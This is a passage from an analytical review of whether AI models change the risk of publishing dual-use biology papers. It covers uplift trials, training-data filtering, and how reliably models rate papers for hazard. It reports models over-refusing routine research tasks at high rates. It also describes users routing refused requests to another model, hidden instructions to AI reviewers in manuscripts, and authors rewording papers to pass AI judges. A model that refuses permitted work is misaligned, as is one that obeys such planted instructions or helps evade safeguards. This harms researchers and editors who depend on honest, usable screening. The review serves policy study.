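Timing is a further difficulty. Anderson wrote that openness improves security "in the long run", but a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, and it was possible partly because the genome was public, but well over a million people had died by then. Someone who could misuse a paper within a few months could act before a vaccine was ready, even at that speed.

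Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm. That may be true of the field as a whole but not of every hazard in it. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons are clearly within reach. A country that can respond quickly to outbreaks may also deter attacks. The case for publishing nearly everything partly depends on defences that governments have not yet built, and it would be much stronger if they were already in place.

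### What supporters of openness would accept

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish everything. In *The fight over flu globalize the discussion*, Fouchier's group objected to one country dominating a decision that affected the whole world, but said they were not questioning the recommendation to remove key details from their own paper. Doherty and Thomas thought the public had every right to insist on safe laboratories, and were willing to consider stronger safety rules if they were agreed globally.

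Voluntary editing is also common. The researchers who studied AI search withheld the templates for generating manipulative content, and those who measured novice uplift published overall results without operational detail. Both groups lost little by doing this because their main findings could be published without the withheld details, unlike those in the first version of the Paraphrase Project paper.

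Some would accept narrow controls on data. In a letter to the US National Institutes of Health, ASM (2025) suggested that funders consider policies to keep sensitive biological data from bad actors, possibly including managed access for trusted users. Bloomfield and his coauthors want such controls, but in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* they write that unfettered access should be preserved "in almost all domains". The Helmholtz Open Science Office's *Open Science as a strategic response to geopolitical and technological developments* (2026) likewise rejects both unrestricted openness and isolation. In *Open Science in an Age of Nationalised Scientific Purpose*, Mathew and Soete argue that governments that treat AI as a strategic asset are eroding the openness and international collaboration that scientific leadership depends on.

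Few of these people would probably object to a private test that helped authors find and cut an unnecessary detail. But a test that could block a paper would face the objection that ASM (2026) raised to the new US policy on high-risk research. The society supports robust oversight, but it complained that the policy combines broad definitions with high penalties, and that the resulting confusion will hold back work on infectious disease. A journal would invite the same complaint if it rejected papers based on an AI test without an agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much.

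## How much one paper adds for an attacker who has AI

Nobody has established how much a single paper would help an attacker who already has a capable AI model, and the argument over blocking papers depends partly on the answer.

AI could make a paper more useful to an attacker by explaining it to more people, or less useful by making it redundant. If a model has already learned the same material from textbooks and earlier papers, withholding the new paper achieves little.

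A model can also make a paper more useful without explaining it. Suppose a job has three steps, and an unaided person has a 60% chance of managing the first, 50% the second and 10% the third (these figures are invented). The chance of finishing is 3%. A model that raises the first two figures to 80% and 70% raises the total only to 5.6%, because most people still fail at the third step. A paper that then raises the chance at the third step to 50% adds 12 percentage points for someone without the model and about 22 for someone with it, because the model gets more people to the step where the paper helps. If the model could already get half of them through the third step, the paper might add nothing.

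### Trials at the computer

Most of the evidence is on a related question, how much a model helps someone who already has the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the largest gain. The researchers gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of hard problems that could be done at a computer. Some participants had only ordinary web access, while others could also use several of the leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

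Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds. On one test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show what they could have done with more time.

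Models working alone also often beat the novices using them, so people who relied on the models more heavily might have done better still. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues set a more demanding written task and found less uplift. They asked 527 non-experts, about a quarter of them assigned to biology, to write plans for hypothetical attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model gave no material uplift in biology, even though specialists rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases. Only the radiological plans met the rule, and they no longer met it when the researchers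 retested the model after its developers had changed it. The rule would exclude improvements from a model that helped people only to revise existing plans, and a specialised paper might help in the same way.

### Trials in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest laboratory trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the latest models at the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,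 with the usual safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

There were some signs that the models helped. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean the models lowered the success rate, to 2.6.

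A smaller study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so it is hard to infer from these figures what novices could do without that help. In the preparatory work, one version of the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the machines did not have.

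### Why written and practical tests disagree

A laboratory procedure works only if every essential step works, whereas a written test gives credit for each right answer. Another explanation from Hong and colleagues is that specialists write the test questions in specialist language, while a novice at the bench may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. They also report that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks, and that the people with AI requested the right materials no more often than the others.

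Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the group without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

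A paper, like a model's output, is mostly text, so a novice would probably have the same difficulty using it to do hands-on work. The laboratory trials are therefore mildly reassuring about papers as well as models. They are much less reassuring about a computational paper, which may need no bench work, or about a reader who already has the manual skills.

The laboratory trials and the eight-task study are also getting old, since they used models released no later than August 2025. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to misuse its Claude models, Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

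### People who already have training

A review posted on an online forum in mid-2026 covered 20 papers, including 11 relevant trials. It similarly concluded that AI helps novices a lot with work at a computer, but that the gains in the laboratory are small and uncertain. Its author could not find any laboratory trial of AI's effect on people with even some training in biology.

Trained people seem to benefit from using AI on written tasks. The review cites an Anthropic trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to work in one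 they don't know.

Anthropic's misuse report gives a rare view of trained people using AI outside a trial. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons:

1. **A mosquito-borne virus.** Someone sought help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. They came through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer had built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model.
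2. **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical.
3. **Poxviruses.** A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposal concerned weakening a virus, and the filters let it through.
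4. **Venoms.** A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same tools could produce harmful compounds.
5. **Toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It says the cases are evidence of state-linked researchers evading its access controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, was more alarmed and called them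 "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Anthropic chose these cases for being notable, from those it had detected, so they cannot show how common such use is. The users were working scientists, a different sort of user from the one most trials study. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts whose main worry about AI was instead that it would lower the barrier for less-skilled people and states.

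Such readers can follow a paper in their own field without a model to explain it. They may want help connecting it with their other reading, and the bird flu researcher did use Claude partly for its knowledge of the scientific literature. The researcher's subject was close to that of the papers the NSABB wanted to redact in 2011. But Anthropic did not identify any paper that made a difference, and nobody can tell from the case what the researcher would have achieved without the published work or without Claude.

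### No trial has varied access to a paper

None of these trials gave a particular paper to some participants and withheld it from others, and it appears that no other published trial has either. In both laboratory trials, everyone could search the scientific literature, so both groups could get help from papers. Probably nobody has directly measured a paper's marginal uplift, meaning what it adds for someone who already has a model and the public literature.

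One task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* comes close to measuring how much one paper adds. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that documented the method behind it. This was the only one of the eight sets of problems on which people with AI did not outperform people without it.

| What participants had | Average score (out of 1) |
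|---|---|
| Internet only | Not tested |
| Internet and the paper | 0.582 |
| Internet and AI models | Not tested |
| Internet, AI models and the paper | 0.534 |

The researchers suspect that people who were given the paper only had to read it, instead of searching for the right source. If so, they no longer needed the model. The study has no score for people with AI and no paper, so it can't show whether people with the model needed the paper. The paper would have added very little if that group had scored about 0.5, but a great deal if it had scored 0.1.

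The scores are also less reliable than those for the other tasks, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and the models sometimes refused to answer. Still, withholding the paper from half of each group would be enough to turn the design into an uplift test of a paper.

### Training on a text and reading it

Without a direct measurement of how much one paper adds, the next best evidence comes from models whose developers removed sensitive text from the training data. How much this evidence can show depends on how training on a text differs from reading it.

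A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights using a large collection of text. Each document changes the weights slightly, and the model has no copy to refer to afterwards. It may retain a fact that appeared in hundreds of documents and lose one that appeared once. But when a user pastes a paper into a conversation, or the model finds it on the web, the whole text is available while the model prepares its answer, including the numbers in the tables. Removing a paper from the training data therefore shows how a model performs without having studied it, but an attacker who has the published paper can still give it to the model.

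Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Even after Moonshot took out a whole category of text, the model could presumably do most of the test with general programming skill, or with relevant material that Moonshot had missed.

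O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with sensitive biology filtered out. The stricter filter removed roughly one document in twelve. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects, but on questions about the missing biology they did no better than guessing in one of the two test formats. Their ignorance largely persisted after further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

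The researchers then used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they were given a passage containing the answer. So a model can use a text on a subject it has hardly studied, and a developer who keeps hazardous biology out of the training data cannot count on that precaution once the relevant paper is public.

The researchers made this test easy on purpose. They wanted questions that a non-expert could answer at once from the abstract, so a person would not have needed the model either. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about web search, that if people can find the information themselves, the model probably adds little. Finding an answer in a passage is also much easier than getting a paper's method to work.

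They also tried a second safeguard, extra training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects. This made the models worse at using the supplied passage, but no version withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

The missing material mattered much more in biology than in hacking, perhaps partly because the biology models were far smaller than Kimi. The tests also involved different kinds of problems. A model can often find a way into a computer system by reasoning and trial and error, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has described to it. If that difference explains the gap, a paper reporting a surprising laboratory measurement will usually add more than one that cleverly combines familiar techniques, at least for a reader with a strong model.

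Specialised biological models should provide a closer test, since Evo 2 and ESM3 did worse on tasks involving viruses their developers had left out of the training data. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the lost performance further training restored.

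### Rebuilding what authors leave out

Authors who cut a sensitive detail from a paper are assuming that an AI model can't supply it from other published work. The evidence on whether models can do this is indirect and conflicting.

Kimi's high score suggests that general ability can make up for much of what developers remove. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its research on distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. The new model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when few of those answers concern either subject. It may have learned the facts elsewhere, but better reasoning seems to help it use them.

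The filtered biology models suggest the opposite, since they were trained on plenty of general text and still could not infer the answers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also cites a study of small language models in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. If larger models were better at filling such gaps, one might have expected filtering to reduce their performance less. But the largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for a frontier model that can search the web.

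Search and other tools could matter a good deal. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a model can do more when software lets it plan its work, use outside tools and act on the results. Cutting details from a paper might therefore stop a chatbot but not an agent that spends a day reading related papers.

Even when a paper's method is removed, an attacker can learn from the rest that something is possible and often roughly how it was done, which saves them from trying approaches that fail. Referees reportedly found the first Paraphrase Project manuscript too vague, but they were judging it by a journal's standards, and there is no public account of anyone asking a model to fill in its gaps.

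Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this on a frontier model, though researchers could run one safely with harmless papers. They would choose papers that appeared after the model's training ended, remove one important detail from each, and let the model search any source except the original paper. Specialists could then check how often the model recovered the detail. Comparing results for different kinds of detail, such as a measured quantity or the order of steps in a procedure, would give editors some idea of which cuts are worth making.

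Even with good measurements, it would be hard to tell how much one paper in a growing literature helps an attacker. Suppose a harmful task requires five pieces of knowledge, and five groups publish one piece each. An uplift test might clear the first four papers, because the published pieces would not yet be enough to complete the task, and flag the fifth, although it contributed no more than the others. If the papers had appeared in a different order, the test would have flagged a different one. Once all five pieces are public, a sixth paper that repeats one of them would pass, because withholding it would make no difference. Moonshot and O'Brien's group avoided this problem by removing a whole subject at once, so their results cannot show how much any single document contributed.

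## How reliable a model's verdict on a paper is

A journal that wanted to test papers with AI soon would probably start by having a model rate them. The largest published trial of this approach is Sharma and colleagues' study of bioRxiv preprints.

### The bioRxiv study

The researchers collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only their titles and abstracts. A keyword filter searched these for names of dangerous agents, technical procedures and policy terms. The terms came from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, rate the 1,000 most recent of these.

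GPT-4.1 gave each paper a score from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual use research of concern (DURC), three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five covered how much practical detail the abstract disclosed. The model rated every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time to keep their order from affecting the result. The researchers averaged the three scores and flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3.

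| Criteria | Papers flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| DURC (9 criteria) | 114 |
| Pandemic potential (3 criteria) | 142 |
| Practical detail (5 criteria) | 53 |
| Any of the 17 | 232 |

Some papers appear in more than one row, and 13 appear in all of them.

The instructions defined a score of 3 as clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence. A paper could therefore score 3 because its design implied a concern, even if the abstract reported no worrying result. One of the pandemic criteria was only whether the research involved a pathogen that could spread widely among people. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a worked example in which a bird flu paper scored 5 out of 5 on that criterion because of the virus's official priority status and its human cases. Presumably any paper about the same virus could also score 5, including one on how to detect it. To that extent, the ratings duplicated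 the keyword filter's results.

Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on a published study of how a bat coronavirus infects cells. The study had a legitimate public health purpose, and the method flagged it on three criteria. The researchers caution that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous.

It is hard to say how often the study's flags were right, for two reasons. Titles and abstracts rarely contain the details that would help an attacker most, which are usually in the methods section, the supplementary files or the code, so an abstract can make a paper look more or less dangerous than it is. The study also had no large-scale human check, so nobody knows how many of the 232 flagged papers an expert would have flagged, or how many of the other 768.

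As a check, the researchers also scored unrelated papers. 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had rejected averaged 0.020 across the criteria, and 500 random arXiv papers averaged 0.001. The 1,000 papers that passed the filter averaged 1.162 with GPT-4.1. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it shows only that a model can tell papers on dangerous microbes from papers on other subjects. Editors need to know whether it can tell a hazardous paper from a harmless one on the same microbe.

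### Whether a model agrees with itself

A rating is of little use if the same model gives the same paper a different score the next day. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic for agreement between raters:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For scores on a scale, large disagreements lower alpha more than small ones. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

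The correction for chance matters a lot when most papers are harmless. Suppose a model sorts the same papers into "flag" and "pass" twice, flags 5% each time, and gives different verdicts on 5% of the papers. The two runs agree on 95% of the papers, but half of those flagged in the first run passed in the second. Two runs that flagged 5% at random would disagree on only 9.5% of the papers, so alpha is 1 − 5/9.5, or about 0.47.

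With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80. Eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. The model was fairly consistent about whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic (0.78), which is close to a question about the paper's topic. It was least consistent on two of the criteria for practical detail, obtaining a dangerous agent (0.33) and turning one into a weapon (0.40). These are much closer to what a misuse test is meant to detect. The inconsistency may be partly because abstracts seldom contain such details. The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote these criteria themselves and that nobody has validated them.

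The results for the nine DURC criteria are hard to interpret because the names in the table of alphas don't match those in the instructions to the model. The sixth criterion, for instance, is immune evasion in the table, but in the instructions it is a change in the tissues that a pathogen infects.

Other studies have found models to be inconsistent judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models repeat their judgments on a standard set of chatbot answers, and the alphas for agreement between runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Using five runs instead of three did not change the alphas significantly. Averaging over more runs usually gives a steadier score than a single run, but it doesn't make the individual runs more consistent.

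A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, because it can make the same error every time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items, but its agreement with another judge was only 0.63 (alpha). For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters.

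### Whether models agree with each other

Sharma and colleagues had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, score the same 1,000 papers. Its average score was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.162. With the same cut-off of 3, it would presumably have flagged far fewer papers. A journal choosing between these models would in effect be choosing between policies, perhaps without noticing. Going by the individual values, gpt-oss-120b reached an alpha of 0.67 on five criteria, although the paper gives the total as ten.

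Hashemi and colleagues saw a similar split when they used models to judge the harmful proposals that other models had derived from 51 papers on language technology. Their rubric had three parts, each scored from 1 to 5:

- **Harmfulness** covered how clear the target was, how severe and widespread the damage would be, and whether existing protections would stop it.
- **Feasibility** covered access to the necessary data and tools, and the skill, time, money and computing power required.
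- **Technical soundness** covered whether the plan was complete and consistent.

The overall score was the average of the three. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one proposal per paper and then judged all the proposals.

| Judge | Average overall score for each model's proposals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

Even gaps this small would matter to an editor who uses a cut-off score. If a score of 4 meant "send to an expert", GPT-4.1's scores would have sent nearly every proposal and Gemini's fewer than half. The models' scores were closest on harmfulness and differed more on feasibility and soundness. In one case GPT-4.1 wrongly recorded that a proposal named its dataset, while both other models correctly recorded that it did not.

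Hashemi and colleagues suggest that the models favoured their own work, but their figures support this only weakly. Grok-3 and Gemini gave their own proposals the highest average, by 0.02 and 0.14 points, but GPT-4.1 preferred Gemini's. The rubric is also flawed, because averaging can give the same score to a catastrophic plan that nobody could carry out and a trivial one that anybody could. The models rated proposals, so the scores do not measure how hazardous the original papers were. No person rated the proposals, so it is unclear which model's ratings were most accurate. The researchers conclude that human evaluation is essential.

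### Whether models agree with experts

The best evidence on biological hazards comes from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard in the attached data. In one part of the study, the researchers asked AI agents to judge whether each task was acceptable on biosecurity grounds. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected only 14.5% to 19.6% of the tasks with a hidden hazard, where a correct rejection also had to include a reason that matched a human reviewer's.

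The models also wrongly rejected routine tasks. In one set-up, a filter run by GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of these tasks before the model could judge them. The model then rejected a third of the rest, although all were based on work that journals had published.

The test was harsher than a journal's would be, since most authors do not hide anything. The filters also left the models few cases to judge, so the percentages are rough. But the models were much newer than GPT-4.1, so old technology is less likely to explain the earlier studies' poor results.

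Models also differ from scientists on more ordinary questions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who rated ideas that AI had generated from the scientists' own preprints. Three models scored the same ideas on the same scale. The models' scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' (1 would be a perfect correlation), and they clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Clustering is a particular problem for screening, because a small change in the cut-off can change the result for many papers.

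People do not agree with each other very well either. Bao and colleagues found that, across 46 conferences, when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. A small model they trained on the scientists' ratings matched the scientists' preferences between ideas slightly more often. Training on expert judgments might also help models assess hazards, if somebody collected enough of those judgments.

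Specific questions seem to produce better agreement. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* reports that two models, human reviewers and the authors agreed 85% of the time on a reporting checklist for medical studies. It covered only 17 articles, and agreement varied more on questions of method. A misuse rubric might work better if it asked specific questions, such as whether a paper gives a complete protocol, instead of how concerning the paper is.

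### False alarms when hazards are rare

Even a model that seldom makes a mistake can be wrong about most of the papers it flags if few papers are hazardous. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous papers that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless papers that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are hazardous, and it depends on how common hazardous papers are.

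In this illustrative example, a preprint server receives 26,000 papers a year, roughly the yearly number in the bioRxiv study, and 10 of them are hazardous. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which is better than anyone has shown a model can do on this task. It can read either every paper or only those selected by a keyword filter like the one Sharma and colleagues used.

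| | Every paper | After a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the model reads | 26,000 | 1,180 |
| Hazardous papers among them | 10 | 10 |
| Hazardous papers flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless papers flagged | about 1,300 | about 59 |
| Precision | 0.7% | 13% |

The model finds the same nine hazardous papers with or without the filter. Without it, the model also flags 5% of 25,990 harmless papers, so an editor would read more than 140 harmless papers for every hazardous one. For even half of its flags to be correct, the model would need a specificity of about 99.97%.

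The assumption of 10 hazardous papers has some basis in old records. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. At that rate, 26,000 papers would include about 10 with dual-use potential. ASM's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review, a rate that would give about 5 in 26,000. Both counts include only papers that editors noticed, so the true number could be higher, but many of those papers may have posed little danger.

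The 13% is probably too optimistic. A keyword filter is unlikely to keep every hazardous paper, and the check on 500 rejected preprints could not show that this one did. If three of the nearly 25,000 rejected preprints were hazardous, a random sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them.

The filter also removes the easy cases. Nearly all the remaining papers mention something dangerous, so the model will probably misjudge more than 5% of them. In the bioRxiv study, GPT-4.1 flagged 23.2% of the filtered papers. At that rate it would flag about 274 of 1,180 papers, and if only 10 of the 1,180 were hazardous, at most 4% of the flagged papers would be.

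The rule for flagging contributes to this, because a paper needed a high score on only one of the 17 criteria to be flagged. If each criterion wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless papers, and the errors were independent, about 16% of harmless papers would be flagged.

The same arithmetic affects anyone who uses a model to count a rare kind of paper. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which tracks how scientists use AI models, calculates that wrongly counting 5% of the papers that only mention a model as using one would inflate the number of papers that use one by about 54%.

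A test with low precision may still be acceptable if it only decides what an expert reads next. In the filtered example, the expert would receive 68 papers a year, a little more than one a week, and would probably see most of the hazardous ones. Low precision would be a serious fault in a test that rejected papers automatically, because 59 of the 68 rejected papers would not be hazardous.

### How many people an uplift test needs

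An uplift test does not rely on a model's opinion of the paper, but it needs a great many people to detect a small effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20% of people succeed at a proxy task with an AI model and the public literature, and that adding the paper raises this to 24%. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.24 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,680*

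The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a paper with no effect would produce a significant result 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The middle terms describe how much results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

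| Success without the paper | Success with the paper | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 24% | about 1,680 |
| 20% | 21% | about 25,600 |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. A trial of that size could detect the effect of a paper that raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, but would usually miss a rise to 24%. For a task that could lead to a pandemic, even the smaller rise would be alarming.

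Running the test on AI alone avoids the recruitment problem, but false alarms would again be a problem if a journal tested many papers. Out of 1,170 harmless papers, about 29 would show a statistically significant increase in success by chance.

### When the model refuses to answer

Refusals would disrupt many misuse tests, and how often they occur depends heavily on the model. Wintermute and colleagues tried 16 combinations of model and software, and the refusal rate on routine research tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard, probably because the routine tasks contained more alarming words.

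*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about designing proteins, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of how well it separated risky questions from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Even that result may partly reflect the questions' topics, since the researchers assigned the risk levels largely from official lists of organisms and toxins. *BioTIER* (2026) found a similarly wide spread, of over 90 percentage points, in how consistently 52 models refused dangerous biology questions.

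One model's refusals can change from day to day. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Turner used a group of AI agents to fact-check the manuscript of his own review of biosecurity research, but he got refusals from nearly every model he tried and finished by hand.

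An editor can therefore learn very little about a paper from a model's refusal. Treating refusals as warnings would mean flagging a lot of ordinary virology, and an attacker could use a model that answers. The researcher at bede.im found that open-weight models consistently answered biology questions. In a small comparison on one clinical research question, a molecular biologist graded the best answers from two of these models above the answer from Claude Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 refused.

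A weaker model may also answer in place of the one the tester chose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had just cut these handovers by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions, but kept them for professional research. A tester who overlooked the switch would attribute Opus 5's failures to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that, for now, biologists and chemists can use only Opus-class models unless they are in special access programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's most capable model for life-science research is open only to vetted organisations. A publisher or testing body would probably need that kind of access, and should record every refusal as a missing result.

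### Weak prompting

A model that does answer may still do less than it could, because results depend on the wording of the request, the tools available and the number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics test AI, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which such differences in set-up mattered much more than the difference between one version of a model and the next. An editor who pastes in a paper and asks a single question gets only a lower bound on what the model could do with it for a determined attacker, who would try for longer.

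Small changes in the wording of instructions can also change whether a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of the opening instruction on five models. For the three models not made by Anthropic, the refusal rate varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the version. Two journals could use the same model on the same paper and reach opposite conclusions because their staff wrote different instructions.

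### Authors who write to pass

Once authors know that a model will judge their papers, some will tailor their writing to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing. In some of the experiments they found, changing a paper's presentation changed a model's judgment even though the scientific evidence was no better. In others, repeated feedback from a model helped to tune a manuscript towards a higher score. People have also found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts.

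Authors who wanted a low hazard rating could do much the same, and most would have no bad motive. A scientist whose vaccine paper keeps getting flagged has good reason to look for milder wording, and a private test with unlimited attempts makes this easy. The reworded paper may be harder for honest readers to understand.

Wang and colleagues warn that tests of AI reviewers on a fixed set of papers can overstate how reliable the reviewers will be once authors adapt. The error rate a journal measures before announcing its test may therefore be lower than the actual rate a year later. The journal could keep its exact instructions secret and change them from time to time, but that would make its decisions harder for authors to challenge.

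### When a pass expires

When a paper passes, the result applies only to the models available at the time of the test, and models change quickly. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, meaning abilities that the person could not get anywhere else. A test with a 2025 model would not show what a paper adds for someone using Fable 5.

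A newer model can be a worse judge. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% worse than earlier versions on their measure of separating risky questions from harmless ones, and was no better at catching the risky ones. A publisher would have to recheck its screening after every change of model, even if the rubric stayed the same.

Retesting papers after publication could warn health agencies or software companies that an old result had become more dangerous. A test report should therefore give the model and its version, the date, the tools and the full instructions, so that somebody can repeat the test later.

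### What a validation study would need

No one has yet measured how often a model's hazard ratings of scientific papers are right. Sharma and colleagues plan to compare their scores with expert labels and to extend the method to full texts, supplements and code.

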